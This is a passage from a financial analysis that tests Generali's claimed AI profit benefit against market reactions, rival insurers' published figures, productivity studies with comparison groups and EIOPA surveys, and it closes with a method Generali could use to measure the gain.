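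Only JPMorgan raised its price target for Generali after the investor day, and it did so in a report on the whole European insurance sector. Teleborsa's *Generali, JPMorgan alza target price e conferma Neutral* (2026) lists increases of 5% to 8% for AXA, Ageas, ASR Nederland and NN Group in the same report. Generali's increase was 4%, the smallest of the five. An improved view of the sector would explain Generali's increase better than the company's AI plans would.

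Generali's shares fell 1.96% to €43.54 on the day of the investor meeting, Radiocor reported. The Milan stock market was down 1.14% near the close, according to Teleborsa. A gap of less than one percentage point is common on an ordinary day and does not show that investors disliked the AI figures.

Even a complete surprise about AI would have had a limited effect on the share price. By the earlier estimate, a lasting €200 million a year would raise net profit by about 2.9%. If investors paid the same multiple of earnings, the share price would rise by the same percentage, about €1.25. But investors had known since March that Generali was aiming for more than €350 million in 2027, so much of that value was probably in the price already.

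The longer share-price record does not isolate the effect of AI either. The shares had risen 122% between Terzariol's arrival at Generali and October 2026, according to il Giornale, far more than a 2.9% increase in profit could justify. They were slightly lower on 18 November than on 6 August, when they closed at €44.83, although Generali had meanwhile gone from expecting to reach its targets to expecting to beat them.

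## How does Generali's AI benefit compare with other evidence?

Generali's French rival AXA has published the most comparable figure. AXA expects AI to bring in €500–700 million a year before tax by 2029, as Rosanes (2026) reported in *AXA tells brokers where it will and won't compete* on 15 September. The figure covers the whole group and is part of Growing Forward, AXA's plan for 2027 to 2029. La Télé's *Axa vise 700 millions d'euros de profit grâce à l'IA* (2026) describes the benefit as recurring and annual, so it is not a three-year total.

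AXA's AI benefit is larger than Generali's in euros, but so are its profits. Its underlying earnings rose 6% to €8.4 billion in 2025, according to AXA (2026). Those earnings are after tax and the AI benefit is before tax, so dividing the benefit by the earnings would overstate AI's share. The table shows both companies' AI benefits after deducting 30% for tax and outside shareholders, as in the earlier estimate for Generali.

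| | Generali | AXA |
|---|---|---|
| AI benefit a year | More than €350 million | €500–700 million |
| Target year | 2027 | 2029 |
| After the 30% deduction | About €245 million | €350–490 million |
| Recent yearly profit after tax | €4.9 billion (2026, annualized) | €8.4 billion (2025) |
| AI benefit as a share of that profit | 5.0% | 4.2–5.8% |

Generali's March ambition therefore falls in the middle of AXA's range, and Generali wants to reach it two years earlier. Each extra €50 million in the higher November target would raise Generali's share by about 0.7 percentage points.

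The two figures may not be measured the same way, though. AXA's is net of investment, according to *AXA* (2026) by Traderzeitung, a German investor newsletter, but Donnet did not say whether Generali's was before or after costs. In the earlier example of a €12 million tool, running costs and the yearly charge for building it reduced the benefit by a third. If costs took the same share of Generali's €350 million, about €233 million would be left, or 3.3% of profit, which is below AXA's range.

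AXA also counts more kinds of gain than Generali. For AXA, Traderzeitung lists winning and keeping customers alongside pricing, underwriting, claims and internal processes, while Generali's ambition probably leaves out most revenue growth. This difference has the opposite effect on the comparison, because Generali would need larger savings to reach the same share of profit.

AXA seems to be relying on AI for a good part of its growth. Its chief financial officer, Alban de Mailly Nesle, wants profit to exceed €10 billion by the end of the plan, La Télé reported. If he meant underlying earnings, they would have to grow by about €1.6 billion from their 2025 level, and AI would account for between 22% and 31% of that growth. The share would be lower if the 2025 results already included some of the AI benefit.

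Much of AXA's benefit depends on unfinished tools. In September, its companies in Germany, France, Switzerland and the UK were still developing uses for its AI hub, such as motor claims automation, according to AXA. Generali's €200 million was a forecast for only six weeks ahead, so it should be more reliable than AXA's figure.

### Running costs at AXA and Allianz

AXA and Allianz have both reported lower cost ratios, but neither shows how much of the improvement came from AI.

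AXA's P&C costs other than commissions fell by 0.4 percentage points of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to AXA's *Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Higher commissions, which De Mailly Nesle attributed to a change in the mix of business, cancelled out the improvement and left the total expense ratio unchanged. Generali's acquisition costs also rose in 2025 while its GEX ratio fell, so the lower GEX ratio doesn't by itself show that Generali's total expense ratio improved.

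On the same call, de Mailly Nesle cited "the first benefits of AI" and said that investments in automation and "shoring", which means moving work to other locations, usually cheaper ones, were paying off. Shoring lowers the same costs as AI but is unrelated to it.

Allianz's *Earnings Release* (2026) for the first quarter shows a fall of 0.5 points in the P&C expense ratio, to 23.7%, which Allianz attributes to revenue growth and productivity gains. Its retail business grew by 8% and its commercial business by 6%. If total revenue grew by about 7%, a fall in the ratio from 24.2% to 23.7% still allows costs to rise by nearly 5%, so Allianz's efficiency gains probably did not reduce its total spending.

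Generali's GEX ratio fell by about 0.5 points in 2025, much like the others. The three ratios are defined differently (Allianz's includes commissions) and cover different periods. Still, they show no sign that AI is cutting Generali's running costs faster than its rivals are cutting theirs. If Generali is ahead, the gain would have to be in pricing or in the claims it pays.

### A claims saving at Aviva

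The British insurer Aviva told investors that overhauling one part of its business, motor claims, had saved more than £60 million in 2024, according to *The future of AI in the insurance industry* (2025) by the consultancy McKinsey, which worked with Aviva on the project. Aviva introduced more than 80 AI models in claims. McKinsey also reports that Aviva cut the time needed to assess liability in complex cases by 23 days and that complaints fell by 65%.

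Aviva's £60 million is 3.4% of its 2024 operating profit of about £1.77 billion. Generali's €200 million comes from the whole group and is 2.5% of its 2025 operating result, so Generali's figure looks low by this measure.

But Aviva's saving came from the whole overhaul, which changed how staff worked as well as the software they used. McKinsey and Aviva also have reasons to publicise a success. The fall in complaints is some evidence that Aviva did not cut its claims costs by treating customers worse. Generali has not published a similar figure for complaints alongside its AI benefit.

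### Why the number of use cases says little

Some insurers publish the number of their AI use cases instead of a profit figure. Zurich's *How do we navigate a safe AI transformation* reports more than 460 generative AI use cases in live operation. AXA's *Reinventing protection with AI* reports 400 that the company has tested and is now scaling up. Generali has 16 priorities and probably many smaller uses that it does not list.

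These totals depend mostly on what a company counts as a use case. EIOPA's survey of generative AI found 957 use cases among all the insurers that took part, only about twice as many as Zurich reports by itself. Zurich operates well beyond the EU and the dates may differ, but it probably also counts smaller pieces of work as separate use cases. An insurer that has a version of its invoice-reading tool for each of ten countries could count one use case or ten.

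The number of AI tools is also a poor measure of how much money they save. For example, one tool that improves motor pricing could save €10 million a year, while 100 writing assistants that save €50,000 each would save €5 million in total.

Zurich also reports more than $2 billion of technology investment. That amount is not limited to AI, and the passage gives no period for it, so it can't be compared with Generali's €1.2–1.3 billion over three years.

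| Insurer | What it has published | Comparable with Generali's AI benefit? |
|---|---|---|
| AXA | €500–700 million a year before tax by 2029 | Yes, with allowance for investment costs and scope |
| Aviva | More than £60 million saved in motor claims in 2024 | Partly, since it covers one business and more than AI |
| Allianz | P&C expense ratio 0.5 points lower in early 2026 | No, because AI is not separated from growth and other savings |
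| Zurich | More than 460 generative AI use cases | No, because it is a count |

### Studies with a comparison group

Companies usually estimate what their own AI saves. Researchers can get a more reliable estimate by comparing people who have an AI tool with similar people who do not. The three studies below took place outside insurance companies, but each covers work that resembles part of insurance work.

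#### Customer service

*Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, examines 5,172 customer support agents at a software company. An AI assistant suggested replies while the agents chatted with customers. The company introduced the assistant gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who already had it with those still waiting for it.

Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents worked faster and better. The most experienced agents gained only a little speed, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

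A claims handler who answers customers' questions does similar work. Resolving 15% more cases per hour means spending 13% fewer hours on the same number (1 − 1/1.15). That is well below the 40% productivity gain Generali expects from claims in the long run. However, the assistant used a much older language model and only suggested text, while Generali's agents are meant to take a claim from the first photos to a proposed payment. The study is therefore a better guide to a tool like KAssis, which helps a handler, than to an agent that does most of the handling.

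The finding about experienced staff matters for complicated claims because insurers tend to give those to their best handlers, who may gain the least from suggestions.

#### Reading and writing documents

In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues gave law students six legal tasks, such as analysing a complaint and drafting a letter. For each task, they randomly assigned each student to use no AI, a reasoning model, or an AI legal assistant that looked up sources before answering, much as an insurance assistant might look up policy clauses.

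Productivity rose by 34% to 140% in the five tasks where the researchers found a clear effect. The reasoning model produced some invented material. Students made about as many errors of this kind with the tool that looked up sources as they did without AI.

Checking whether a policy covers a loss and reading a surveyor's report are both similar to this work. But the students did short, separate tasks, while an underwriter also talks to brokers, negotiates and waits for information. If an underwriter spends 12 hours of a 40-hour week on documents and AI doubles the speed of that part, it saves 6 hours, or 15% of the week. Austria's public health insurers had a similar experience with data entry.

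#### Ordinary use at work

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied a much wider group in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark about their use of AI chatbots, then linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations, and included customer support staff, office clerks and accountants.

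Users said they saved about 3% of their working time on average. The researchers found no significant change in pay or recorded hours in any occupation, and they could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

The 3% is the workers' own estimate from the first two years after ChatGPT appeared, and today's models can do far more. The study also covers chatbots that people use as they like, rather than systems built into a company's claims process. Its most useful result for Generali is that workers did some of their tasks faster, but this did not show up in the hours they worked.

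### Is €200 million a lot?

The studies provide a way to check whether Generali's figure is reasonable. If its 88,000 employees cost €70,000 each, as assumed earlier, the payroll would be about €6.2 billion. The next table shows what different time savings would be worth.

| Working time saved across the group | Value of the time | If half of it becomes lower costs |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (Danish survey) | €185 million | €92 million |
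| 6.5% | €400 million | €200 million |
| 13% (customer service study) | €800 million | €400 million |

Generali could reach €200 million if staff saved 6.5% of their time and half of that turned into lower costs. That 6.5% is half the time saving in the customer service study, where the AI was much weaker than today's. Generali would need less than 6.5%, because its AI benefit probably also includes gains from pricing and more accurate claims payments. A 1% reduction in P&C claims would cover the whole €200 million even if staff saved no time.

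The €200 million is modest for a group of Generali's size. The €350 million is more demanding but still looks possible, especially as the tools improve. A claim of €1 billion would be harder to believe, because staff would have to save about 16% of their time across the whole company and Generali would have to turn all of that time into lower costs.

The same table shows why a reasonable size does not prove that the gain is real. If Generali's staff saved time but worked the same hours, as in Denmark, the company could multiply the hours saved by their wages and estimate a benefit of €185 million, even though its costs had not fallen. An outsider could not tell from that figure whether they had.

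AXA's similar figure is weak support for Generali's. Both are forecasts by managers, and AXA published its range two months before Generali's investor day. An insurer that has seen a rival's number may be reluctant to announce a much smaller one. Insurers with disappointing results are also less likely to publish a figure, so the figures investors see are probably better than average.

### How widely European insurers use AI

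AI was already common in European insurance before Generali's current plan began. In its *Report on the digitalisation of the European insurance sector* (2024), EIOPA found that 50% of the non-life insurers and 24% of the life insurers in its survey were using AI. Another 30% of non-life insurers and 39% of life insurers expected to start within three years. Insurers used AI in pricing, claims handling and fraud detection, among other areas. EIOPA's definition includes the predictive models that insurers have used for years, so the figures do not measure the spread of generative AI.

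The higher share in non-life insurance fits Generali's description of its AI use, since most of the tools it names deal with property, motor and health claims. The higher share also means that many of Generali's competitors are making similar savings. Because of that competition, Generali may pass part of the gain on to customers, even if it has measured the gain correctly.

EIOPA's later survey of generative AI gives less support to the larger gains Generali expects from AI agents, since few of the use cases involved agents. Many insurers can show that software reads a document correctly, but very few have run agents on live claims long enough to know how much the agents save or how often they make expensive mistakes.

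### How Generali could measure the gain

Generali could produce better evidence because it introduces its tools gradually. It could compare offices that have a tool with offices that don't have it yet, as the software company in the customer service study did.

Suppose ten claims offices each take 60 minutes per claim, and Generali gives five of them an AI agent in January. By December, those five take 48 minutes and the other five take 57, perhaps because there were more simple claims that year. The agent therefore saved about 9 minutes per claim, or 15%. A before-and-after comparison of the five offices with the agent would give 12 minutes, or 20%, because it would include the 3 minutes they would have saved anyway.

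The comparison works best if Generali chooses the first five offices at random. If it starts with offices that have the most enthusiastic managers or the newest computer systems, those offices might have improved faster than the others even without the agent. Generali would also need to compare claims payments, appeals and complaints in the two groups, since an agent could save 9 minutes by approving claims that a handler would have questioned.
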